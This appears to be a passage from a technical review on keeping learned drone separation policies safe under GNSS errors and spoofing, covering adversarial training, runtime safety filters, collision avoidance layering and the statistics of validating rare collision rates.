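Suppose two drones, each flying at 20 m/s, are on course to collide where their routes cross at right angles. If each reported position is wrong by 60 m east–west and 60 m north–south, and the errors point in the most misleading directions, the reported positions predict a miss of 170 m, so a controller with a 100 m threshold would not act. Speed errors matter more the earlier the controller acts. An error of 2 m/s shifts the predicted position by 36 m over 18 seconds and by 240 m over two minutes, as much as the ownship gained by slowing down in the earlier crossing example.

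Rahman and colleagues worked out what such errors do to the usual hand-written way of detecting conflicts. The method assumes that both aircraft keep their current velocities, and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be:

$$t=\frac{v\cdot x}{\|v\|^2},\qquad d=\|x-v\,t\|.$$

Here *x* is the intruder's position relative to the ownship, and *v* is the ownship's velocity minus the intruder's. The method reports a conflict if *d* is below the required separation and the intruder will come within that distance within a set look-ahead time. With errors in *x* and *v*, the chance of detecting a real conflict is below 50% when the intrusion is exactly one look-ahead time away. The system repeats the check as the aircraft approach each other, so it may detect the conflict later, but with less time to resolve it.

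The study also compared two conflict-resolution rules in BlueSky. One makes the smallest velocity change that clears the protected zone, and the other pushes the aircraft further apart at their closest point. The second rule prevented more intrusions, especially when the aircraft approached each other slowly, because a small error is enough to cancel a minimal manoeuvre. A learned policy needs a similar margin, and the Frisco reward provides some by penalising any distance under 500 m.

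Lost messages cause a different kind of error. If a drone brakes at 1.02 m/s² while its broadcasts are lost for 10 seconds, and its neighbours assume it held its speed, it will end up 51 m behind its assumed position. *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks* (Panda and Guo, 2023) studied lost messages alongside deliberately false inputs, and measured conflicts, collisions and fuel use.

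An aircraft that never broadcasts is harder to deal with, because it does not appear in the policy's observation and correcting the reported positions cannot reveal it. Either the ownship needs another sensor, such as radar or a camera, or the other aircraft needs a transmitter. *Validation of e-Conspicuity and Conflict Detection and Resolution Services in GA-UAS Encounter* evaluates one such transmitter for light aircraft and drones, which authenticates its satellite positions to make them harder to fake.

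### Training with false positions

One remedy is to corrupt the data during training so that the policy learns to act sensibly on bad information. Zongo and colleagues did this in BlueSky simulations of drones modelled on Amazon's MK30. The drones fly two routes of about 10 km that cross and later merge, and an approach within 100 m counts as an NMAC. At each step, with probability *R*, the simulator replaces the drone's observation with a false one. The false values can differ from the true ones by up to 60 m in each position coordinate, 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading.

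The training program chooses the errors with a formula:

$$\text{false observation}=S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big).$$

*S* is the true observation, κ lists the largest allowed errors, and ∇*V* is the slope of the value estimate, meaning how much the expected reward changes with each input. The formula moves every input as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the estimate. It needs only one calculation per step, whereas other forms of adversarial training search for the worst error by repeated trial.

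A "teacher" policy first trains on accurate data and is then frozen. A second policy trains on corrupted data, with two penalties added to the usual PPO loss. One applies when the policy acts differently on true and false observations of the same traffic. Without this penalty, performance fell sharply once more than half of the observations were false. The other applies when the policy departs from the teacher on accurate data. When it was left out, the policy had many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) even with accurate data.

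The ordinary policy had almost no NMACs until about 25% of observations were false, and the robust one until about 35%. With 95% false, the ordinary policy had about 18 NMACs per episode and the robust one about 5. Robust training helped considerably under heavy corruption, but five NMACs per episode would still be far too many.

The study also proves a limit on the reward that the robust policy can lose to false data:

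$$\text{expected loss}\le\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

*Q*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible size of the total future reward, and *B* measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between true and false observations. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and 35% corruption, the fraction is about 35. The loss can never exceed 2*Q*<sub>max</sub>, so the formula gives a tighter limit only if *B* is below about 0.0017. The paper does not give a measured value of *B*. The limit is also on lost reward, and a small loss can still include an NMAC.

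Because the formula lowers the value estimate, the network tends to rate the false traffic picture as more dangerous than the real one. An attacker who wanted two drones to collide would instead make them appear safely apart. The errors also come and go at random from one step to the next. Zongo and colleagues point out that a real attacker may take over a receiver and gradually shift its reported position away from the true one, and they expect robust training to help less in that case. They did not simulate lost or delayed messages.

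Random position errors are easier to cope with than persistent ones. Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, trained one policy with random position errors and one without. Both did better than the hand-written rule that pushes aircraft further apart, and they differed little in losses of separation. A plausible reason for the small difference is that random errors partly cancel out over many decisions. Developers who test only with random errors could therefore conclude that a policy copes well with bad data, even though it has never faced persistent errors.

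The ground-based solver of Fremond and colleagues was most resilient when trained on several kinds of disturbance at once. It was weak in traffic where no aircraft cooperated and all could change their intentions, which suggests that training on bad data cannot make up for not knowing what other aircraft will do.

Training against one kind of attack can make a policy worse against another. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) simulated one learning drone among moving obstacles and added satellite spoofing that none of the policies had trained on. The best existing robust method completed 20% to 24% of missions, fewer than an ordinary policy with no robust training. Their own method, which trains on errors that grow in stages, completed 99% to 100% under a fixed kind of spoofing. The obstacles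 followed set paths, so the experiment doesn't test how one misled aircraft can mislead others.

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a controller that switches between several robust policies based on recent results. It produced shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than a single robust policy. But an assessor would have to examine every policy and the switching between them, including switches halfway through an encounter.

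Designers have also tried to make a trained policy more reliable without retraining it. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) describes an early example for separation control. The module made five copies of each observation, added small random errors to each, and ran each copy through the network five times with randomly chosen units switched off. It drew one action for each copy from the results and took a majority vote. In simulated airliner traffic with a 3-nautical-mile separation minimum, the average number of aircraft that got through one unfamiliar route layout without a conflict rose from 25.69 to 29.81, apparently out of 30. The tests used new routes but accurate positions, so they show little about how well the module handles position errors.

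### Two uses for a pessimistic estimate

A more direct approach is to work out how bad the traffic could be, given the possible errors, and act on that. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei compared two ways of doing this with the same policy, which had trained only on accurate data. They modelled the errors as

$$o=(1-R)\,s+R\,\xi,\qquad |\xi-s|\le\kappa,$$

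where *s* is the true state, *o* is what the drone receives, and ξ is a false state that an adversary chooses to hide danger. *R* is now the severity of the error, from 0 to 1, and no longer its probability. The bounds κ are again 60 m for each position coordinate and 2 m/s for speed, so every reported number is within *R*κ of the truth. Headings are always correct.

The drone cannot know *R*, so the designers assume a value, *R*<sub>max</sub>. At 0.7, each true coordinate should be within δ = 0.7 × 60 = 42 m of the reported one. The safeguard then moves both drones towards each other:

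$$p_i^\star=\tilde p_i-\delta\,\operatorname{sign}(\tilde p_i-\tilde p_j),\qquad p_j^\star=\tilde p_j+\delta\,\operatorname{sign}(\tilde p_i-\tilde p_j).$$

A tilde marks reported positions and a star marks pessimistic ones. If two drones report positions 300 m apart on an east–west line, the safeguard treats them as 216 m apart. It also adjusts the speed it assumes for each drone by up to 1.4 m/s, so that they appear to close faster.

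When the drones are already close in one direction, the printed formula wrongly moves them past each other. If they report positions 10 m apart east–west and 30 m apart north–south, a distance of 32 m, the "worst case" puts them 92 m apart. A drone following 300 m behind another on an east–west route, with a reported offset of 2 m to the north, would appear 82 m to the south. Stopping each shift when the separation in that direction reaches zero would fix this, and the code may already do so. The paper also does not explain where the ownship should appear when it has one intruder ahead and another behind, since it cannot move towards both.

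The first safeguard, *action filtering*, checks the policy's chosen action with a *control barrier function*. This is a number, *h*, that measures the safety margin and should never fall below zero:

$$h=\|r\|^2-D^2+\alpha\,r\cdot v.$$

*D* is the 100 m minimum, *r* is the ownship's position relative to the intruder, and *v* is its relative velocity. The last term is negative when the drones are closing, and α, in seconds, sets how much it counts. The filter predicts *h* one second ahead for each of the three actions and accepts an action only if

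$$h_{\text{next}}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}.$$

In this formula, γ limits how fast the margin may shrink and is not the discount factor. The study set it to 0.2, so the margin can shrink by at most 20% per second.

Suppose the pessimistic estimate puts the ownship 250 m behind an intruder and closing at 20 m/s. With α at 5 seconds, *h* is 62,500 − 10,000 − 25,000 = 27,500, so the next value must be at least 22,000. If the ownship holds its speed, the predicted value is 19,900, which is too low. If it slows by 2.57 m/s, the predicted value is about 23,800, which is high enough. The filter would replace "hold" with "slow down". When several actions pass, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's choice, and when none passes, it picks the one with the highest predicted margin.

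The second safeguard, *observation filtering*, replaces the reported positions and speeds with the pessimistic ones before they reach the policy. The drone then carries out the policy's chosen action unchanged.

### What the two safeguards achieved

Each episode simulated about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes in BlueSky, with 100 episodes for each setting. The settings differed in the severity of the errors, *R*<sub>max</sub> and α.

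Action filtering made almost no difference. With *R*<sub>max</sub> at 0.7 or less, the filter seldom changed the policy's action. At 1.0, it replaced nearly every action when the real errors were small, without making the drones safer. Increasing α made the results worse, and at 20 seconds the filtered policy had more NMACs than the unprotected one.

Observation filtering worked much better. With *R*<sub>max</sub> at 0.7 and α at 5 seconds, the numbers of NMACs per episode were:

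| Actual severity, *R* | Unprotected policy | Corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate data) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

On average, the safeguard reduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from about one per 270 flights to one per 3,250. The average minimum distance between drones rose from 250 to 375 m. The safeguard still helped at full severity, when position errors reached 60 m but it allowed for only 42 m.

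With accurate data, however, NMACs rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. These rates come from only about two and eight events, so the size of the increase is uncertain. An increase is still plausible, because a drone that slows for a nonexistent danger gets in the way of the drone behind it. With *R*<sub>max</sub> at 1.0, the filter again did worse than the unprotected policy on accurate data, and at 0.1 it gave little protection once the errors became serious.

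Whether to leave the filter on all the time depends on how often the data are bad. At a severity of 0.25, it prevents 0.17 NMACs per episode, and with accurate data it adds 0.06. If *q* is the share of flights with bad data, the two effects balance when

$$0.17\,q=0.06\,(1-q),$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.26. A permanently active filter would therefore reduce NMACs only if more than about a quarter of flights had errors of this kind. The true break-even share is probably higher for ordinary satellite errors, because the simulated ones always pointed in the most dangerous direction.

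An operator could instead turn the filter on when the receiver reports poor signals, or raise *R*<sub>max</sub> on streets with tall buildings. Zongo and Wei suggest values of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for urban canyons and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. This should work for reflected signals, but a spoofed receiver may report good signals, so the operator would need a separate check, such as comparing the satellite-based position with one from motion sensors or cameras.

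The 90% reduction may also depend on the kind of error. At 95% corruption in the earlier robust-training experiment, the ordinary policy had about 18 NMACs per episode, compared with 0.67 for the unprotected policy at full severity in this one. Both experiments used the same position and speed bounds, but the earlier one also corrupted headings and switched between true and false data at random, and the amount of traffic may have differed. Neither paper explains the gap. Testing the filter on the earlier errors would show whether it can handle those too.

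### Why did correcting the data work better?

Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the barrier function looks only one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that play out over a whole encounter. Overriding one action can interrupt such a sequence. Correcting the observations instead lets the policy carry out the whole sequence, based on a more cautious picture of the traffic. The results for α fit this explanation, since the action filter did worse when it intervened in more encounters.

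But the two safeguards also give the policy different data. Under action filtering, the policy still acts on false positions, and the filter only checks the actions it chooses. At most settings the filter accepted nearly all of them, so the drones behaved almost as if they had no filter. The experiment therefore shows that correcting the data helped, but not how much harm comes from overriding a policy that has good data. A third arm that corrected the observations and then checked the actions would separate the two effects and might combine the safeguards' advantages.

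The action filter in this study was also basic. Its designers wrote the barrier function by hand and added it after training, and the drone had only three possible actions. *LEARN* (2025), a study of learned navigation for groups of drones, instead includes a safety filter in training. When the filter activates, the policy stops receiving the reward for saving energy and flying smoothly, which encourages it to return to safety first. A separation policy trained this way could learn to work with its filter. The filter could also look further ahead, as Agent Mallard does when it simulates traffic before issuing an instruction.

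### What the guarantee assumes

The researchers caution that only action filtering offers a guarantee that does not depend on the policy, because the filter can reject any action that fails its test. With observation filtering, safety still depends on the policy responding well to the corrected observations. A regulator who wants proof might therefore prefer action filtering, even though it did worse in the simulations.

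The mathematics behind the guarantee is simple. If *h* starts at zero or above and never shrinks by more than 20% per step, it can never become negative. For this to keep real drones apart, several other things have to be true:

- The position and speed errors stay within the assumed bounds, the headings are correct, and every intruder is broadcasting.
- At least one action always passes the test. Two drones flying straight at each other will eventually run out of speed changes that pass.
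- The drone can do what the filter predicts. The filter assumes an instant speed change of 2.57 m/s, but the Frisco model of the same drone brakes at 1.02 m/s², which takes 2.5 seconds. In the example above, braking at that rate gives a next value of about 21,300, so slowing down would fail the test too.
- The intruder keeps its speed and heading for the next second, even though it is running the same software.
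- An action that is safe for one intruder is safe for all. A drone with one aircraft close ahead and another close behind may have no such action.
- The test holds for every possible true state. The filter checks only the state with the smallest margin now, and the same action could lead to a worse result from another state within the error bounds.

The experiment suggests that the assumptions did not hold, since the filtered drones had about as many NMACs as the unprotected ones. The study reports that there was almost always an action that passed, but rare exceptions could still explain the NMACs. A 10 km flight at 20 m/s involves about 500 decisions, so 65 drones make roughly 32,500 per episode. If no action passed in one decision in 10,000, there would be about three such decisions per episode, compared with 0.24 NMACs.

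The assumed error bound is especially hard to justify, because a satellite receiver's error cannot be guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance. ADS-B, the system that crewed aircraft use to broadcast their positions, therefore reports a radius and the probability that the error exceeds it. *Framework for Determining Lateral Minimum Separation Distance Using ADS-B Information* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) considers two commonly reported radii, 185 m and 75 m, each with a probability of at most one in 10 million as long as the equipment has no faults. The drone filter's allowance of 42 m in each coordinate, or 59 m diagonally, is smaller than either. If the filter used 185 m instead, it would treat each pair of drones as 370 m closer together than their reported positions, and most nearby traffic would appear to be about to collide.

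Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that position errors follow a bell curve, since most are far smaller than the radius. They calculated how far apart air taxis the size of a Joby S4 must stay to meet a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. With the 185 m radius, the required separation was 128 m. Reducing the radius to 75 m lowered it to 105 m, and making faulty broadcasts 100 times less likely lowered it to 88 m. Once positions were fairly accurate, a rare equipment failure was the main obstacle to flying closer together.

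This gives a regulator a risk figure to check, but the calculation depends on strong assumptions. It covers only sideways separation and assumes that aircraft always avoid a collision if they detect each other. It also assumes that navigation and detection fail independently, although both use satellite positions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and leave it for later work.

### Collision avoidance as the last layer

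If the policy and its safeguard both fail, a separate collision avoidance system may still prevent a crash. Most large aircraft currently use TCAS II. *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Roux, Perotto and Picard, 2025) reports that ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, resolves conflicts better and issues fewer unnecessary instructions.

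The last layer helps most when it has its own source of data. TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft by timing the replies to its radio signals, so a false satellite position does not affect that measurement. If a small drone's collision avoidance uses only broadcast positions, the same spoofed signal can hide an intruder from both layers.

Bad position data can make estimates of overall risk too low. The air taxi study by Chen and colleagues multiplied its collision estimate by 0.005 to account for ACAS X, which assumes the system works equally well whatever caused the NMAC. If bad position data caused the NMAC and also affect collision avoidance, the factor should be closer to 1. An operator would need separate estimates for NMACs with good and bad data.

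The learned policy and the collision avoidance system can also interfere with each other. Suppose a drone is 100 m behind another at the same altitude and closing at 10 m/s. The collision avoidance system tells it to climb at 3 m/s, which would put it 30 m above the other drone when it catches up in 10 seconds. If the policy then speeds it up by 2.5 m/s because of a third drone, it catches up after 8 seconds and is only 24 m higher. Slowing down would have given it more time to climb.

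The policy may also respond wrongly to the climb. In Zongo and Wei's experiment, it received only horizontal positions, so a drone that had climbed out of danger would still appear to be in the way. Its neighbours might brake unnecessarily and create new conflicts behind them, and the climbing drone could enter the path of traffic at another height. Badea and colleagues note that researchers have usually studied strategic and tactical methods separately, and that the methods perform less well when used together. Tactical control and collision avoidance could also perform less well when combined.

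Giving collision avoidance priority is a simple way to reduce the interference. While it is active, the drone would ignore speed advisories and broadcast that it is manoeuvring, so that nearby aircraft do not rely on its planned route. Developers would also have to decide when the policy takes over again, because the drone may then be at a height or speed that never occurred in training. They could test the handover by running both systems in the same simulation, feeding them the same false positions, and letting aircraft fly on after an NMAC instead of deleting them.

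## How much simulated flying would show that the risk is low enough?

Simulating the policy, its safeguard and the collision avoidance system together gives a count of failures. To judge that count, an assessor needs a limit on the failure rate and enough simulated flying to be confident that the true rate is below it. For the limits common in aviation, experiments like those over Frisco are tens of thousands of times too short.

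### Choosing a target

A target level of safety is the highest accident rate an authority will accept, usually stated per flight hour. For aerospace systems it is often one accident per billion hours or lower, according to *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018).

Researchers disagree about the right safety target for air taxis. Kim and colleagues aimed for one fatal accident per billion hours, whereas *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* allowed 0.94 collisions per 100,000 hours, a rate 9,400 times as high. UKRI (2022), the UK's research funding body, said that setting targets for specific new kinds of flight was among its highest priorities.

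The more lenient target is probably a mistake. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours for US general aviation and about one per 650 million for jet airliners worldwide. A target of 0.94 per 100,000 hours would allow 38 times as many collisions per flight hour as general aviation has now. The most likely explanation is that the figure covers fatal accidents of every kind, of which mid-air collisions are a small share. If so, the limit of seven aircraft per window, which met this target, is much less safe than it appeared.

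Drones carry nobody, so the harm from a collision comes mainly from wreckage falling on people. *Safety Targets for Urban Air Mobility Vehicles* (Cheung, van der Geest and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the risk to third parties, in the Netherlands, although it covers passenger vehicles. For a drone, the acceptable collision rate depends on what it flies over. If one collision in 100 injured somebody, a limit of one injury per 10 million hours would allow one collision per 100,000 hours. The acceptable rate would be lower over a crowded street, where a collision is more likely to injure somebody.

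The number of accidents the public will see depends on total flight hours as well as the rate per hour. The FAA forecasts 1.6 million air taxi departures in the sixth year of service. If each flight lasts 15 minutes, that is 400,000 flight hours a year, and one collision per 10 million hours would mean one every 25 years. With 100 times as much traffic, the same rate would mean four a year.

### The rule of three

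Suppose an authority sets the limit at one collision per 10 million flight hours, and a simulation runs for *N* hours without one. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λ*N*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

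By the rule of three, if no collisions occur in *N* hours, the collision rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per 10 million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours without a collision. If one collision occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the test needs 47 million hours. If two occur, it needs 63 million.

Real flying cannot supply enough hours. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so the world fleet would need 40 years without a collision to support a rate of one collision per billion hours.

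Simulators are much faster. The Frisco training took about seven hours on one graphics card and covered roughly 6,700 flight hours, summed over its 20 drones. At that speed, 30 million flight hours would take about three and a half years on one card, or two weeks on 100 cards. Testing against a target of one per billion hours would take 100 times as long.

The rule applies to one frozen policy. If a developer fixes a fault and retrains, the count restarts at zero. Testing many versions and keeping one that had a clean run also weakens the evidence. If 20 versions all have a true rate exactly at the rule's limit, each has a 5% chance of a clean run, and the chance that at least one has a clean run is 64%.

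### A worked example

The settings of the satellite-navigation safeguard experiment show how far a typical study is from these numbers. Each episode of *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* had about 65 drones on routes of about 10 km, with a cruising speed of 20 m/s. A flight takes 500 seconds, so one episode contains

$$65\times\frac{500}{3600}\approx 9\ \text{flight hours},$$

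and 100 episodes contain about 900. If none of the drones had come within 100 m of another, the NMAC rate would be below 3/900, or about 0.0033 per hour, with 95% confidence. That is one NMAC per 300 flight hours. With accurate data, the unprotected policy actually had two, which raises the upper limit to about one per 140 hours.

These are rates of close approaches, not collisions. Comparing them with a collision target requires the share of NMACs that end in a collision, which is missing. If two drones at the same height collide when their centres pass within 2 m of each other, and all closest distances between 0 and 100 m are equally likely, then 2% of NMACs are collisions. The bound of 0.0033 then becomes about 0.000066 collisions per hour, or one per 15,000 hours, which is still 660 times the limit of one per 10 million hours.

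### Converting near misses into collisions

The conversion factor, the share of NMACs that become collisions, can change the answer more than millions of extra simulated hours. Katz and colleagues, in their review, put it below 10% for crewed aircraft, with an NMAC defined as coming within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. Chen and colleagues used 0.5% in their air taxi study. They measured that figure in simulations with no separation control, counting aircraft within 10 m of each other as a collision and within 150 m as an NMAC.

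That 0.5% is surprisingly low. If closest distances are evenly spread, passes within 10 m should be 10/150, or 6.7%, of passes within 150 m. The simulator probably counted every time step an aircraft spent too close, rather than every encounter. The number of steps spent inside a circle grows with its area, and (10/150)² is 0.44%, close to the published 0.5%. The study's other counts fit this explanation. With no intervention, it recorded 467 losses of well clear per flight hour, or about 78 per ten-minute flight, although each aircraft had only 29 others in the air with it.

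The factor is reasonable for NMACs counted in the same way, but it would underestimate collisions about 13-fold if applied to a study that counts each encounter once. A factor measured without separation control may also be wrong for a policy's failures. A policy that acts slightly too late produces many passes at 90 m and few at 5 m, while one misled by false positions may produce as many at 5 m as at 90 m.

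Chen and colleagues multiply their estimate by a further 0.005 to allow for ACAS X. This factor comes from a table in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) and applies when an aircraft always follows both vertical and speed advisories. For a pilot in the same table who ignores all advisories 10% of the time and otherwise may follow only some of them, the factor is about 0.16. This raises the estimate for seven aircraft per window from 0.66 to 21 collisions per 100,000 hours. An automatic response would do better than this pilot, but an operator would have to show how reliable it is.

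### Is two against eight a real difference?

Comparing two controllers also takes more data than it may seem. With accurate positions, the drones had two NMACs in 100 episodes without the observation filter and eight with it. If the filter made no difference and the events were independent, each of the ten would be equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of a split at least as uneven as two against eight is

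$$2\times\frac{1+10+45}{2^{10}}\approx 0.11.$$

Chance would produce such a split about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the filter does harm. The earlier estimate that the filter is a net benefit only if about a quarter of flights have bad data depends on this difference and could be far off. If the same rates had continued for another 100 episodes, giving four against 16, the probability would have fallen to about 1.2%.

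The evidence that the filter helps is much stronger. At full severity, there were about 67 NMACs without it and eight with it, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

The calculation assumes that NMACs occur independently, but one traffic jam at a merge can cause several within a minute. If six of the eight came from one episode, the evidence of harm would be even weaker. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many episodes had at least one NMAC.

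### Simulating encounters instead of hours

In sparse traffic, most flight hours contain no close encounter, and simulating them teaches little. An *encounter model* generates only the encounters. The usual steps are:

1. Engineers search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other.
2. They extract each aircraft's speed, height, turn rate and climb rate.
3. They fit two probability models, one for the starting situation and one for how it changes from moment to moment. The models preserve links between the quantities, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.
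4. They draw a random start and step it forward, as often as they like, to create new encounters.

The models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the resulting test sets had 75 million encounters. The probability of an NMAC in that set was 0.000436 with the older TCAS and 0.000363 with ACAS X, a 17% reduction.

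Engineers calculate the NMAC rate per flight hour by multiplying the probability of an NMAC per encounter by the number of encounters per hour. If an encounter occurs once every 100 flight hours, a few minutes of simulation can replace 100 hours of flying, so 300,000 simulated encounters cover 30 million flight hours.

There is hardly any recorded air taxi traffic, so encounter models for air taxis depend on expert judgement. A tactical policy can also create new encounters, because each time it slows a drone, the one behind may get too close. Tests that start from a fixed set of two-aircraft encounters will miss these, so developers would need to simulate whole streams of traffic from several minutes before the conflict and measure the encounter rate with the policy running.

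### Risk ratios

With an encounter model, the risk ratio used for the New York policies becomes a weighted comparison of the same encounters with and without the system:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{NMAC in encounter } i\text{, with the system})}{\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{NMAC in encounter } i\text{, without it})},$$

where *w* is a weight that reflects how common each encounter is in real traffic. Because both runs start from the same encounters, the ratio needs less data than two separate rates would, and errors that affect both runs equally cancel out.

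Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts collision risk about 8-fold when one aircraft carries it and 62-fold when both carry it and their pilots respond. These reductions correspond to risk ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires systems equivalent to TCAS to achieve risk ratios of 0.18 against aircraft without a system and 0.04 against aircraft with one. ASTM's target for small drones is also 0.18 when the intruder broadcasts its position.

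Katz and colleagues (2022) calculated a collision avoidance logic that could only accelerate or brake, at about 0.6 m/s², and it met none of these targets. Its risk ratios were 6 to 69 times those of logics that turn or climb, and it alerted three to four times as often. It could not resolve head-on encounters at all, and it also failed in overtaking ones. A speed-only policy therefore cannot serve as its own last layer of protection, but this result does not count against speed advisories issued two minutes ahead, when small changes have time to work.

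A controller can also have a good risk ratio but an unacceptable collision rate. With nine aircraft per window, the learned air taxi policy reduced estimated collisions from 145 to 24 per 100,000 hours. The ratio of 0.16 would satisfy a limit of 0.18, but the collision rate is still 25 times the study's lenient target. In dense traffic, an assessor therefore needs the absolute rate as well as the ratio.

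### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the exaggeration. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a set of conditions *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability used in the simulation, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{failure in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

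Suppose a navigation fault affects one encounter in 10,000, and the policy has an NMAC in 10% of those encounters and in no others. The true probability of an NMAC is one in 100,000, so ordinary simulation would need 10 million encounters to produce about 100 NMACs. If the fault is instead put into half of the encounters, 2,000 are enough, since about 1,000 have the fault and about 100 of those end in an NMAC. To correct for the added faults, each NMAC is given a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000.

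The saving depends on knowing which conditions make failure likely. Suppose the policy also fails in one of every 50,000 encounters without the fault, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true probability is then three times as high, but the 1,000 fault-free runs have only a 2% chance of including such a failure, so the estimate will most likely remain a third of the true value. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak warn that neglected regions can cause errors of many orders of magnitude.

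The *cross-entropy method* finds a suitable *q* by simulating a batch of runs, picking those that came closest to failure, adjusting *q* to make such runs more likely, and repeating the process. Researchers have used it to estimate failure probabilities for aircraft collision avoidance systems, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). However, if the first batches lead towards one kind of failure, the method may never sample another.

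*Splitting* leaves the conditions unchanged and instead copies runs in which drones get close to each other. The engineer saves every run in which two drones come within, say, 500 m, restarts many copies from that point with fresh random events, and repeats this at 300 m and 100 m. If one run in 100 gets through each stage, the probability of an NMAC is one in a million, and a few thousand runs per stage are enough to estimate it. After several rounds, however, all the copies may descend from a handful of original runs and share their peculiarities.

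Engineers can also break an accident into parts and simulate only the parts that need it. Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* combined simulation with a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures lead to an accident) to assess an automated air traffic control system that NASA had proposed. The method ran more than ten times as fast as ordinary simulation, and its risk estimates differed from those of ordinary simulation by only about 10%. That speedup helps, but it is far smaller than the gap in the drone example, which is more than 30,000-fold.

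### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* answers a different question: what is the most probable way for this system to fail? It uses reinforcement learning against the controller. A second learner controls the disturbances, and its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in an NMAC,}\\-d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

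where *R*<sub>E</sub> is a bonus that is zero or more, *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft, and *p*(*x*|*s*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in situation *s*. A search goes as follows:

1. The learner picks a disturbance, such as a gust or a lost broadcast, and the simulator moves forward one step.
2. When the run ends, the learner receives the bonus or the distance penalty, plus the logarithms of all the probabilities along the way.
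3. It tries new sequences, favouring those that scored well, and keeps the best one.

The distance penalty and the logarithms guide the search towards near misses that are plausible. Suppose an NMAC follows either from six lost broadcasts in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, or from a single gust with a probability of one in 1,000. The total is −13.8 for the broadcasts and −6.9 for the gust, so the search reports the gust, which is 1,000 times as likely.

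Lee and colleagues tested an ACAS X prototype this way. The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time, found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one case, three aircraft exchanged contradictory coordination messages in pairs and all received the same climb rate, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw, which confirms that the method can find real ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) also found more failures, and more likely ones, than their comparison methods did.

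A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. Developers of a learned policy could run this comparison whenever they retrain it, because a new version can be safer on average and still fail in situations that the old one handled.

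The learner was designed to cause failures, so the 18 it found in 100 searches are not a failure rate. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that none exist. The ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. Some of the failures involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, which the simulator left out.

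### Why more simulation cannot correct the simulator

All these methods reduce the statistical error from having too few runs, but not the error from a simulation that differs from reality. Suppose the data link fails once per 100,000 flight hours, and one failure in 100 leads to a collision. These failures alone would cause one collision per 10 million hours, which uses up the entire allowance. If the simulated link never fails, even three billion simulated hours without a collision will not reveal the problem.

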